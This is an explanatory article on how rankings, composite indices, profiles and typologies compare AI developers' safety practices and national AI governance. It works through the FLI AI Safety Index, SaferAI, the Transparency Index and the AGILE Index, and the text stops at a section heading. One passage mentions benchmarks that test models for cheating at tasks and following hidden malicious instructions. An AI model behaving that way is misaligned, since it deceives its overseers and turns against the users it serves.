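# Typologies and rankings in the comparison of AI developers and national AI governance

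## What are rankings, composite indices, profiles and typologies?

Non-profit groups, consultancies and business schools regularly publish comparisons of how companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) manage the risks of their systems and how countries govern the technology. They usually combine many observations into one score for each company or country and list the scores from best to worst. Some publishers instead present several scores side by side, or sort the companies and countries into types. The choice of form matters because two companies at opposite ends of a ranking can belong to the same type.

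### The objects of comparison and their users

A developer's safety practices are what it does to find, limit and report the dangers of its models. They include tests for dangerous abilities before release, rules on who may halt a launch, and a safety framework, the developer's published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, six US companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that lists four such practices: internal controls on models in training and in use, a team to oversee the controls, an assessment by outsiders, and an independent board committee to receive the findings.

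A company with good practices could still do badly on tests of how its models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes how the start-up Gray Swan runs models through 17 benchmarks for problems such as cheating at tasks and following hidden malicious instructions.

A country's governance regime consists of the laws, institutions, enforcement and policies it uses to govern AI, and is separate from the size of its AI industry. South Africa hosts cloud regions from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, yet it came eleventh of 54 African states in a governance index that the Nairobi-based Lawyers Hub published in July 2026, according to ITWeb's *SA has Africa's deepest AI infrastructure but lags on governance*.

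People want different things from these comparisons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies partly to press them to change, and includes recommendations with each company's grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* suggests that corporate buyers use the same grades to judge how a supplier governs itself, and warns against treating them as a ranking of products. The ITWeb column used South Africa's eleventh place to argue about domestic policy, a few months after the responsible minister had withdrawn a draft AI policy that cited non-existent sources. A regulator may want to know whom to inspect and for what. An investor might look for signs of future legal trouble, and a researcher for data to compare with causes and outcomes.

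### Three invented companies

An indicator is one observed item that a rater scores, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy. A dimension is an aspect on which cases can differ independently of other aspects, and it normally includes several indicators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, has 37 indicators in six dimensions, called "domains".

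Suppose a rater scores three companies from 0 to 10 on how thoroughly they test their models and on how much they disclose about them.

| Company | Testing | Disclosure | Composite (mean) | Rank | Type, if 5 or more counts as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 1 | High testing, low disclosure |
| Birch | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2 | Low testing, high disclosure |
| Cedar | 7 | 1 | 4.0 | 3 | High testing, low disclosure |

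A profile lists a company's scores on several dimensions without combining them. Here, the two middle columns, testing and disclosure, give each company's profile. A reader can work out all the other columns from the profiles, but not the profiles from the other columns.

A composite index is one number made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. A weight sets how much one dimension counts relative to another. Here the rater has taken a plain mean, so each dimension has a weight of one half. Alder's 9 for testing makes up for its 3 for disclosure. A reader who has only Birch's 5.5 cannot tell whether it came from 4 and 7 or from 10 and 1. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual on the subject, lists as a drawback that composites may disguise serious failings in some dimensions.

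A ranking is an order of cases from first to last on one scale. In the handbook's terms, the order is complete, with no incomparability, meaning that for any two cases, one ranks above the other or they tie. A ranking doesn't show the distances between cases. Alder leads Birch by half a point and Birch leads Cedar by one and a half, but their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. A case's rank also depends on the other cases' scores. If Birch raised its testing score to 6, its mean would be 6.5 and Alder would drop to second, though Alder had changed nothing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth in the institute's index and that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, but places alone do not show how much of either move was the company's own doing.

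A typology is a set of types, each defined by a combination of values on two or more dimensions. *Putting Typologies to Work* (Collier, LaPorte and Seawright 2012) describes how typologies are usually built, as a table whose rows and columns are the dimensions and whose cells are the types. If the line between low and high scores is set at 5, Alder and Cedar share a cell, although the ranking puts them at opposite ends. If it is set at 8, Birch and Cedar share a cell (low on both) and Alder is alone. The typology therefore keeps the pattern of high and low scores but loses the distances within a type, and which cases share a type can depend on where the rater draws the line.

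The OECD handbook describes a long disagreement between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators believe that a summary figure can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of the media and policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators, because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. A typology combines dimensions without needing weights, so it doesn't fit either position very well, but its cut points can be criticized as arbitrary in much the same way.

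### What the numbers permit

Whether the mean in the table is legitimate depends on what kind of number a "7 for testing" is. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist Stevens sorted measurements into four scale types by which changes one can make to the numbers without changing what they record. For example, converting a length from inches to centimetres changes the number but not the length it records. As Hand restates the principle in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), one should use only statistics whose results still hold after such changes.

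| Scale | What the numbers record | Harmless changes | Statistics the scale permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Counts, most common value | Which ministry is responsible for AI |
| Ordinal | Also more or less | Any that keeps the order | Also the median and percentiles | Letter grades |
| Interval | Also equal distances | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Also the mean and standard deviation | Date on which a law took effect |
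| Ratio | Also equal ratios, from a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also ratios ("twice as many") | Number of safety staff |

Scores from expert judgement are usually safest to treat as ordinal, because the rater is confident that a 7 is better than a 4 but less sure that the gap equals the one between 4 and 1. If only the order is meaningful, the rater can relabel 7 as 8.5 and 8 as 8.7 and leave the other scores unchanged. This raises Birch's mean to 6.25, above Alder's 6.0, so the two swap ranks although neither company has changed.

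Letter grades raise the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute converts its letters to the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. On that scale, a fall from B to C lowers the score as much as a fall from D to F, which may be appropriate but does not follow from the letters alone.

Stevens wrote that means of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, but he accepted that they often lead to fruitful results and advised caution with the conclusions. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and argue that old criticisms of the classification remain unanswered and that it does not account for decades of progress in data analysis. The scale types are most useful in company comparisons for checking particular claims. Alder ranks above Cedar on both dimensions, so no relabelling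 that preserves the order of the scores can put Cedar ahead. Alder's lead over Birch depends on the spacing of the scale, so a careful rater would give it little weight.

Typologies contribute more to measurement than their nominal categories suggest, for two reasons. First, some typologies contain a partial order, as Collier and colleagues point out. In a two-by-two typology, a company high on both dimensions ranks above those in the other three cells, and a company low on both ranks below them, but the two mixed cells have no natural order between them. Second, counting depends on classification. Mair (2008), following the political scientist Giovanni Sartori, argues that researchers must settle what a thing is before they ask how much of it there is. For example, they have to decide who qualifies as safety staff before they can count them.

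### Level and shape

Alder differs from Cedar in a different way than it does from Birch. The psychologists Cronbach and Gleser studied such differences in people's test scores in *Assessing similarity between profiles* (1953), and their three terms, which the workshop slides *Person-Target Profiling* (2003) define plainly, also apply here. Elevation, or level, is the mean of the scores in one profile. Scatter measures how far the scores spread around that mean. Shape is the pattern that remains after profiles are adjusted to have the same level and scatter.

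To measure how different two profiles are, Cronbach and Gleser add up the squared differences between corresponding scores. For Alder and Cedar this gives (9 − 7)² + (3 − 1)² = 8. Subtracting each company's own mean from its scores turns both profiles into +3 and −3, and the distance between them falls to zero. This is because Cedar's scores are both two points lower than Alder's, so the profiles differ only in level.

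For Alder and Birch, the sum is (9 − 4)² + (3 − 7)² = 41. After subtracting each one's mean, Alder's profile is +3 and −3, Birch's is −1.5 and +1.5, and the sum is still 40.5. Nearly all of the difference between them is in the pattern, but the composite shows only the half-point gap in level.

A single score loses little information when cases differ mainly in level, because a company that is better at one thing is then better at most things. When cases differ mainly in shape, meaning their pattern of strengths and weaknesses, averaging hides the differences. Whether AI developers or national regimes differ mainly in level or in shape is an empirical question.

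Cronbach and Gleser warn that two cases are similar only with respect to specified dimensions. Alder and Cedar have profiles of the same shape on testing and disclosure, but the shapes might no longer match if the security of their computer systems were added as a third dimension.

### Difference and merit

"Alder tests more than Birch and discloses less" is a description. To judge that Alder is better than Birch, a rater must make at least two further decisions: which direction is good on each dimension, and how much of one dimension is worth giving up for the other.

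People can disagree even about whether a higher value on an indicator should raise or lower a score. The OECD handbook gives the example of researchers who move between countries. An analyst studying one country's brain drain would count more movement as worse, while an analyst studying how countries learn from one another would count it as better. Similarly, one rater may credit an AI company for openness because it lets anyone download its model, while another may mark it down because the company can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

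Typologies can be purely descriptive, but people often come to use them like rankings. The consultancy BCG sorts more than 75 economies into six types by their exposure to AI and their readiness for it. Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China* explains that the types reflect combinations of these two dimensions rather than a simple ranking, but it also reports that Japan and South Korea have joined the "top tier" and that eight economies have moved to a more advanced category. Names such as "AI Pioneers" and "AI Emergents" also make it hard not to read the types as a ranking.

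### Five tests of a better comparison

According to the OECD handbook, a composite index is justified by its fitness for the intended purpose and its acceptance by peers. This standard is sensible but too loose for choosing between a ranking, a profile and a typology, and five narrower tests are more useful for that choice.

Validity is the extent to which scores capture the concept they are supposed to measure. For example, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable in quality, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Even an accurate score of the policy's text would therefore be a poor measure of how well employees are protected.

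A comparison is reliable if another competent rater would reach the same result from the same evidence. The institute averages the grades of seven experts and keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed. Typologies have their own reliability problem near the cut. If a rater gave Birch one more point for testing, its composite would rise only from 5.5 to 6.0, but Birch would move into the type that is high on both dimensions.

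The easiest way to compare these formats is by how much information they keep, and profiles always keep the most. But profiles of nine companies on 37 indicators contain 333 separate results, and few readers will take in all of them. The handbook's case for composites is largely that people find them easier to interpret than a long list of indicators.

Whether a ranking or a profile is more useful depends on the decision. A buyer who requires a disclosure score of at least 5 can choose only Birch, but would have chosen Alder by following the ranking. A regulator looking for weak testing should also look at Birch, because its testing is weak. A foundation awarding a single prize for overall performance needs a way to order the three, which the profiles alone don't provide.

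The last test is resistance to gaming, which depends on how far a company or government can raise its score without improving what the score stands for. Cedar could publish a stack of documents, lift its disclosure score from 1 to 7, and overtake Alder with a mean of 7.0, without running any extra tests. That is real progress for a reader who cares about disclosure, but a reader who takes the composite for a measure of safety would be crediting Cedar mostly for paperwork. A profile shows where the gain came from, but it also gives the rated party more results to choose from when it advertises itself. When the business school IMD published its digital and AI ranking of 70 countries in 2026, the Saudi state news agency announced more than a dozen separate placings, between second and eleventh, which Arab News relayed in *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD's 2026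 ranking*.

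## How are AI developers rated, and why do the ratings disagree?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades nine companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are American-owned, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The institute chose them based on their models' rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, and their continued investment in new systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model near the top at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment.

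### How the institute arrives at a grade

Thirty-five of the 37 indicators come from the December 2025 edition. The two new ones, both in the Current Harms domain, cover major safety incidents and military use.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
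| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling future systems, monitoring of models in internal use, safety research |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reports, voluntary codes, stance on safety laws |

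The Future of Life Institute's staff collected public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. The staff sorted the evidence by indicator into grading sheets. They added notes on Chinese law because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary pledges than American ones and respond more to state rules and standards.

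Seven outside experts read the sheets and gave companies a letter grade for each domain within their expertise. The 37 indicators organize the evidence, but the institute set no weights for them within a domain and used no formula to turn them into grades. A reviewer who thinks a company's treatment of whistleblowers matters more than its legal structure can therefore base the governance grade on how it treats whistleblowers.

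After the experts finish grading, the institute averages their grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators, like Existential Safety, or ten, like Information Sharing.

### The grades of July 2026

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing | Overall grade | Score |
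|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | F | 0.47 |
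| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | F | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its table but a C+ in one passage of its text. Axios reported the C, which fits the numerical scores better. All nine scores match the letters in the table if a company must reach a letter's full grade-point value to earn it. Under that rule, OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and xAI's 0.65 is just below the 0.7 needed for a D−.

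The institute seems to have rounded the domain grades down in the same way. Anthropic's six letter grades average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66, and the other eight companies' grades also average less than their scores. If so, an F could stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7. The rounding matters when scores are close. Z.ai ranks one place above Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a point, although Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grades in five domains and a better one in the sixth.

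In Risk Assessment, the reviewers credited the three leading companies with running structured tests, working with outside testers and paying people who find flaws. None of the nine companies tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do harm. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside tests took place relative to its own use of a model, and those tests ended after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers criticized the delay, but they couldn't make the same criticism of companies that hadn't disclosed their timing.

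The Current Harms domain combines benchmark results with real-world incidents. Alibaba Cloud did better on the benchmarks than the reviewers expected. xAI failed the domain, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors.

Some grades reflect things that the domain's name doesn't suggest. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, yet both got a D− for Safety Frameworks. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing relevant commitments.

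The institute admits that it can't easily tell poor safety practices from undisclosed good ones, because most of its evidence is what companies choose to publish. It also can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It treats benchmark results as a floor, since they miss problems such as self-harm among chatbot users.

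The institute also concedes a tension between letting experts weigh the evidence as they see fit and holding them all to one standard. For example, several of the nine companies seek defence contracts, but the reviewers explicitly weighed such work only in Anthropic's case. The reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

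The institute campaigns against extreme risks, and its choice of what to grade reflects that. Existential risk strategy makes up a sixth of its index, though the institute says the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. No company has a lower letter grade in any other domain than in Existential Safety, so leaving that domain out would raise every company's letter average. One indicator in Information Sharing is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. The companies' stance on regulation is also an indicator, and one of the seven reviewers is president of Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. None of this makes the grades wrong, but a reader who doesn't share the institute's priorities will learn more from the domain grades than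 from the overall one.

### SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored only these twelve documents for SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management. A company therefore gets no credit for good research or for tests that it describes elsewhere. They gave three reasons for this. First, a framework is a formal commitment, while a research paper may record a single experiment. Second, some companies publish far more than others, so counting everything could favour larger companies. Third, the documents that accompany individual models vary in depth, even within one company, so they are hard to score consistently.

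The study used 65 criteria in four dimensions. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept for each kind of harm. A framework that doesn't mention the matter gets 0%, partial treatment gets 25%, and exemplary treatment gets 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the dimensions, a second scored governance, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency. The study then weighted the criteria by judged importance and counted the four dimensions equally.

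| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
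| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

SaferAI released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, and no company reached 50% in any dimension. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that AI companies were nowhere near having strong practices. That is a fair reading, but it depends on a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. They also set a more attainable target by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these scores would get 54%, three times the median of 18%.

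The companies' specific weaknesses are more informative than their total scores. Hardly any company commits to looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Most also lack an executive whose job is to oversee risk.

The scores measure what companies promise on paper. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its tests, although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful habits but a thin document would score too low. The method also checks whether a promised process exists, not whether it is any good, so a company can score well for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything.

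SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, and then ranked that framework third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. The authors disclose this in a footnote. Even if they didn't favour G42 when scoring, the connection may have helped its rating, because a document written with help from the rater is likely to address what the rater looks for. G42 does best on governance, where only Anthropic scores higher.

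The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized the new version for weakening Anthropic's pledge to pause development unilaterally. The institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the table above is best read as a record of how the earlier frameworks were rated.

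### Ratings of transparency and of preparation

A third rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. The index has 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. For example, a company gets credit for disclosing the energy it used to train the model, however high the figure is.

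The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, earning points for six disclosures that no other company made. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group with an average of 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. IBM is missing from both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's assessment, so readers can infer little from its 95 about how it handles severe risks.

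Each score depends partly on how willing the company was to work with the raters. The team asked companies to write their own transparency reports and compiled the information itself for six that didn't: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that wrote reports and took part more fully scored considerably higher. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

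The average was 58 in 2024. It fell partly because several companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. But the team also rewrote the indicators and raised the standard for several of them, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The rankings also changed. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

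One of the paper's lead authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues report that they had finalized the scores by then, that he took no further part, and that a co-author reviewed his contributions.

On AI Lab Watch, an earlier website run by one person, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies on what they were doing to prevent an existential catastrophe. The seven scoring categories included risk assessment, safety research, security and planning. He called the scores and weights largely judgment calls and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." The site is still useful for seeing how raters come to disagree, but it can't serve as a guide to current practice because Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

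### The results side by side

The table shows how the nine companies in the AI Safety Index fare in the three more recent ratings. For the transparency index, it gives each company's group, and its score if the team's published summary includes it.

| Company | AI Safety Index (0 to 4.3) | SaferAI | Transparency index (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | Middle group |
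| Google DeepMind (Google in the transparency index) | 2.01 | 20% | Middle group |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | Middle group |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No framework | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud (Alibaba in the transparency index) | 0.87 | No framework | Middle group (26) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Bottom group (14) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No framework | Middle group (32) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No framework | Bottom group |

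The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's assessment have five companies in common, and they agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two ratings were independent. The Future of Life Institute took both the indicators and the evidence for the index's Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a framework, the institute's reviewers may never have seen it either. For safety research, the institute drew on AI Lab Watch's records.

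The tenth pair is Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI rates Meta slightly higher, at 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the institute also rates Google DeepMind well above Meta. The ratings disagree even more about DeepSeek. Its transparency score is more than twice xAI's, but it ranks below xAI in the AI Safety Index.

### Scope, measurement and weights

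Investors have had this problem for longer. They use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to judge how responsibly corporations behave, and the agencies that sell these ratings often disagree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, worked out where the disagreement comes from. They distinguished three sources:

- **Scope.** Raters cover different attributes. One counts lobbying and another ignores it.
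- **Measurement.** Raters cover the same attribute but use different indicators for it. One judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.
- **Weights.** Raters attach different importance to the same attribute.

Suppose two raters score Alder, one of the three companies invented earlier. The first gives it 9 for testing and 3 for disclosure and weights them equally, for an overall score of 6.0. The second gives it 6 for testing, 3 for disclosure and 2 for security, with weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter. Its overall score is then 4.25, which is 1.75 lower.

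Measurement accounts for 1.5 points of the gap, because the raters are three points apart on testing and both give it a weight of 0.5. Weights account for another 0.75, because both raters score disclosure at 3, which adds 1.5 to the first rater's total but only 0.75 to the second's. Scope narrows the gap by 0.5, because only the second rater counts security, which adds that much to its total. Two ratings can therefore be close simply because their differences happen to cancel out.

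Real agencies use hundreds of indicators and don't share a list of categories, so Berg and colleagues built one. They obtained the ratings and all 709 underlying indicators from six agencies and sorted the indicators into 64 categories. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score, then used regression to estimate the weights that would turn the agency's category scores into its published ratings. The estimated weights reproduced the ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy, enough to compare the agencies part by part.

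The main analysis used 924 firms that all six agencies rated in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. The results were similar with data for 2017 and with a standards body's categories.

Critics of composite indices usually start with the weights, so 6% is a surprisingly small share. If it held for AI ratings, agreeing on weights would do little to bring the raters' results closer together. The raters would first have to agree on what to assess and what counts as good evidence of it.

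By contrast, Berg and colleagues note that credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 99%. Credit raters all estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and financial reporting has had a century to converge. ESG performance is less clearly defined, and companies have broad discretion over what they report. AI safety is also less clearly defined than default risk, and AI developers have similar discretion over what they report.

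### Which source is visible in the AI ratings

Nobody can apply the full method to AI developers yet, because it needs hundreds of firms that several raters have all scored, and the AI Safety Index and SaferAI have five in common. But the published categories and scores are enough to identify the source of disagreement in particular cases.

Raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind mostly because the ratings cover different things. AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind above Meta on safety research (52% to 25%), risk assessment (29% to 6%) and planning (26% to 0%). SaferAI counts such work only if the framework commits the company to it. Stelling and colleagues explain their own result by noting that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

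AI Lab Watch and the institute both rate Google DeepMind above Meta. No choice of weights would reverse that order, because Google DeepMind scores higher in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories and all six of the institute's domains. The choice of weights could explain SaferAI's order, because the two companies are only one point apart overall, and Google DeepMind leads on risk treatment while Meta leads on the other three dimensions.

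The institute's Safety Frameworks domain helps to separate differences in scope from differences in measurement. Its reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but gave their own grades, and they reversed SaferAI's order by giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Because the two ratings have nearly the same scope, something else must explain the reversal. Like SaferAI, the reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling, but they marked the company down for weak treatment of chemical and biological risks and for undisclosed thresholds. They may also have weighted the four indicators differently, and both companies had revised their frameworks by 2026. The gaps are so small that neither order deserves much confidence.

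Ratings can disagree because they were made at different times. Berg and colleagues could rule this out because they compared ratings from the same year. That is harder with AI ratings, because companies rewrite their policies within months and the ratings compared here are up to a year apart.

DeepSeek's ratings also differ mainly because the two indexes cover different things. The transparency index has indicators for training data, computing power and model design, which the AI Safety Index lacks. The AI Safety Index instead bases a sixth of its overall score on safety frameworks, and xAI has published one while DeepSeek hasn't.

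Two raters can cover different things under the same category name. AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risk, more than Google DeepMind's 13% and Meta's 0%. In the institute's Information Sharing domain, xAI has a D, lower than Google DeepMind's B− and Meta's D+. AI Lab Watch's category covers whether companies share information on incidents, risks and capabilities. The institute's ten indicators also cover the instructions that companies give their models, the voluntary codes they have signed and their lobbying on safety laws.

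Whether this is a difference in scope or measurement depends on how narrow the categories are. It is a difference in measurement if lobbying falls under "information sharing", which the raters measure differently, but a difference in scope if lobbying is its own category, which only the institute covers. Berg and colleagues faced the same choice, and they note that all of the divergence would have counted as scope if they had matched only identical indicators. Their 56% and 38% therefore depend partly on how broad their 64 categories are, although the second set of categories gave consistent results.

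The difference in measurement is clearer for whistleblowing, which both the institute and the transparency team cover. The transparency team gives companies credit for disclosure. The institute's reviewers also judge the quality of the policy and the company's record, so they could count Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against the company.

Berg and colleagues also found that agencies that scored a firm highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This rater effect, or halo effect, explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they had accounted for the firm and the category. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could show the same effect, since one person may grade the same company in several domains. Anthropic has the best or joint-best letter grade in all six domains, which might reflect consistently good work or reviewers' generally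 good opinion of the company. The reviewers' separate grades would help distinguish these explanations, but the institute keeps them confidential. SaferAI publishes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so an outsider who suspects a halo effect can rescore a framework one criterion at a time.

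## How do indices rank national AI governance?

Indices of national AI governance usually measure more than laws and regulators. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 40 countries on 43 indicators, ranging from data centres and patents to AI laws and public trust. China came first and the United States second. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) introduced the index to its readers and argued that such measures can help build trust in AI.

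Four Chinese organizations produced the index, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A national science programme and Beijing's municipal science commission paid for it. The chief scientist, Yi Zeng, is also a board member of a Chinese national AI governance committee, so he has a formal tie to one of the governments his team ranks.

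### The weights in the AGILE Index

The indicators fall into 17 dimensions, which are grouped into four pillars. The team averages a country's indicators to get its dimension scores, averages those to get its pillar scores, and averages the four pillars to get the total. Each pillar therefore counts for a quarter of the total. But the pillars have different numbers of dimensions, so a dimension counts for less in a pillar with more dimensions.

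| Pillar | Dimensions | What they cover, for example | Weight of each dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 3 | Research papers, supercomputers, private investment | 8.3% |
| Governance environment | 2 | Recorded AI incidents, general quality of government | 12.5% |
| Governance instruments | 7 | AI strategy, oversight bodies, AI laws, international commitments | 3.6% |
| Governance effectiveness | 5 | Public trust in AI, women's share of researchers, open models | 5.0% |

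Recorded AI incidents are the only indicator in their dimension and make up an eighth of the total score. Fewer incidents earn a higher score. Having a comprehensive AI law is one of three indicators in one of seven dimensions, and its weight in the total is 1/84, or 1.2%, so incidents count about ten times as much. The incident data come from four public trackers, which can't distinguish a country with unreported incidents from a country with none.

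### Scaling and missing data

Dollars, patents and survey answers need a common scale before anyone can average them. For most numerical data, the team starts from this formula:

score = 25 × (x − μ) / σ + 50

Here x is the country's raw figure, μ is the mean of all the countries and σ is their standard deviation. (The appendix calls σ the variance, which is probably a mistake.) An average country gets 50, and a country two standard deviations above the mean gets 100. The team limits scores to between 0 and 100. Where a few countries have far higher figures than the rest, it repeats the scaling in several rounds so that smaller countries' scores don't all bunch together. Many indicators also combine a total with a figure per person or relative to GDP, so that both size and intensity count.

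A country's score therefore depends on which others are in the sample. For example, a country with 120 data centres scores 62.5 if the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 40. If adding smaller countries lowers the mean to 80 and the standard deviation stays the same, its score rises to 75. The sample grew from 14 countries in the 2024 edition to 40 in the 2025 edition.

The team scores laws and strategies on a fixed scale. A country gets 100 for a comprehensive AI law in force, 50 for a published draft, and 0 for anything less. EU members get 100 because of the EU's AI Act.

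When a figure is missing, the team takes last year's figure, if there is one, and multiplies it by the indicator's average growth across all countries. Otherwise it fills the gap with the average of the country's other indicators in that dimension. A country that scores 80 on two indicators and has no data on the third gets 80 for the third. If its true score there were 20, its dimension score would be 60, so countries can benefit from having no data where they are weak. This matters most for public attitudes, where one of the main sources is a survey of 32 countries, so at least eight of the 40 countries needed another source or an estimate.

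### Why China and the United States swapped places

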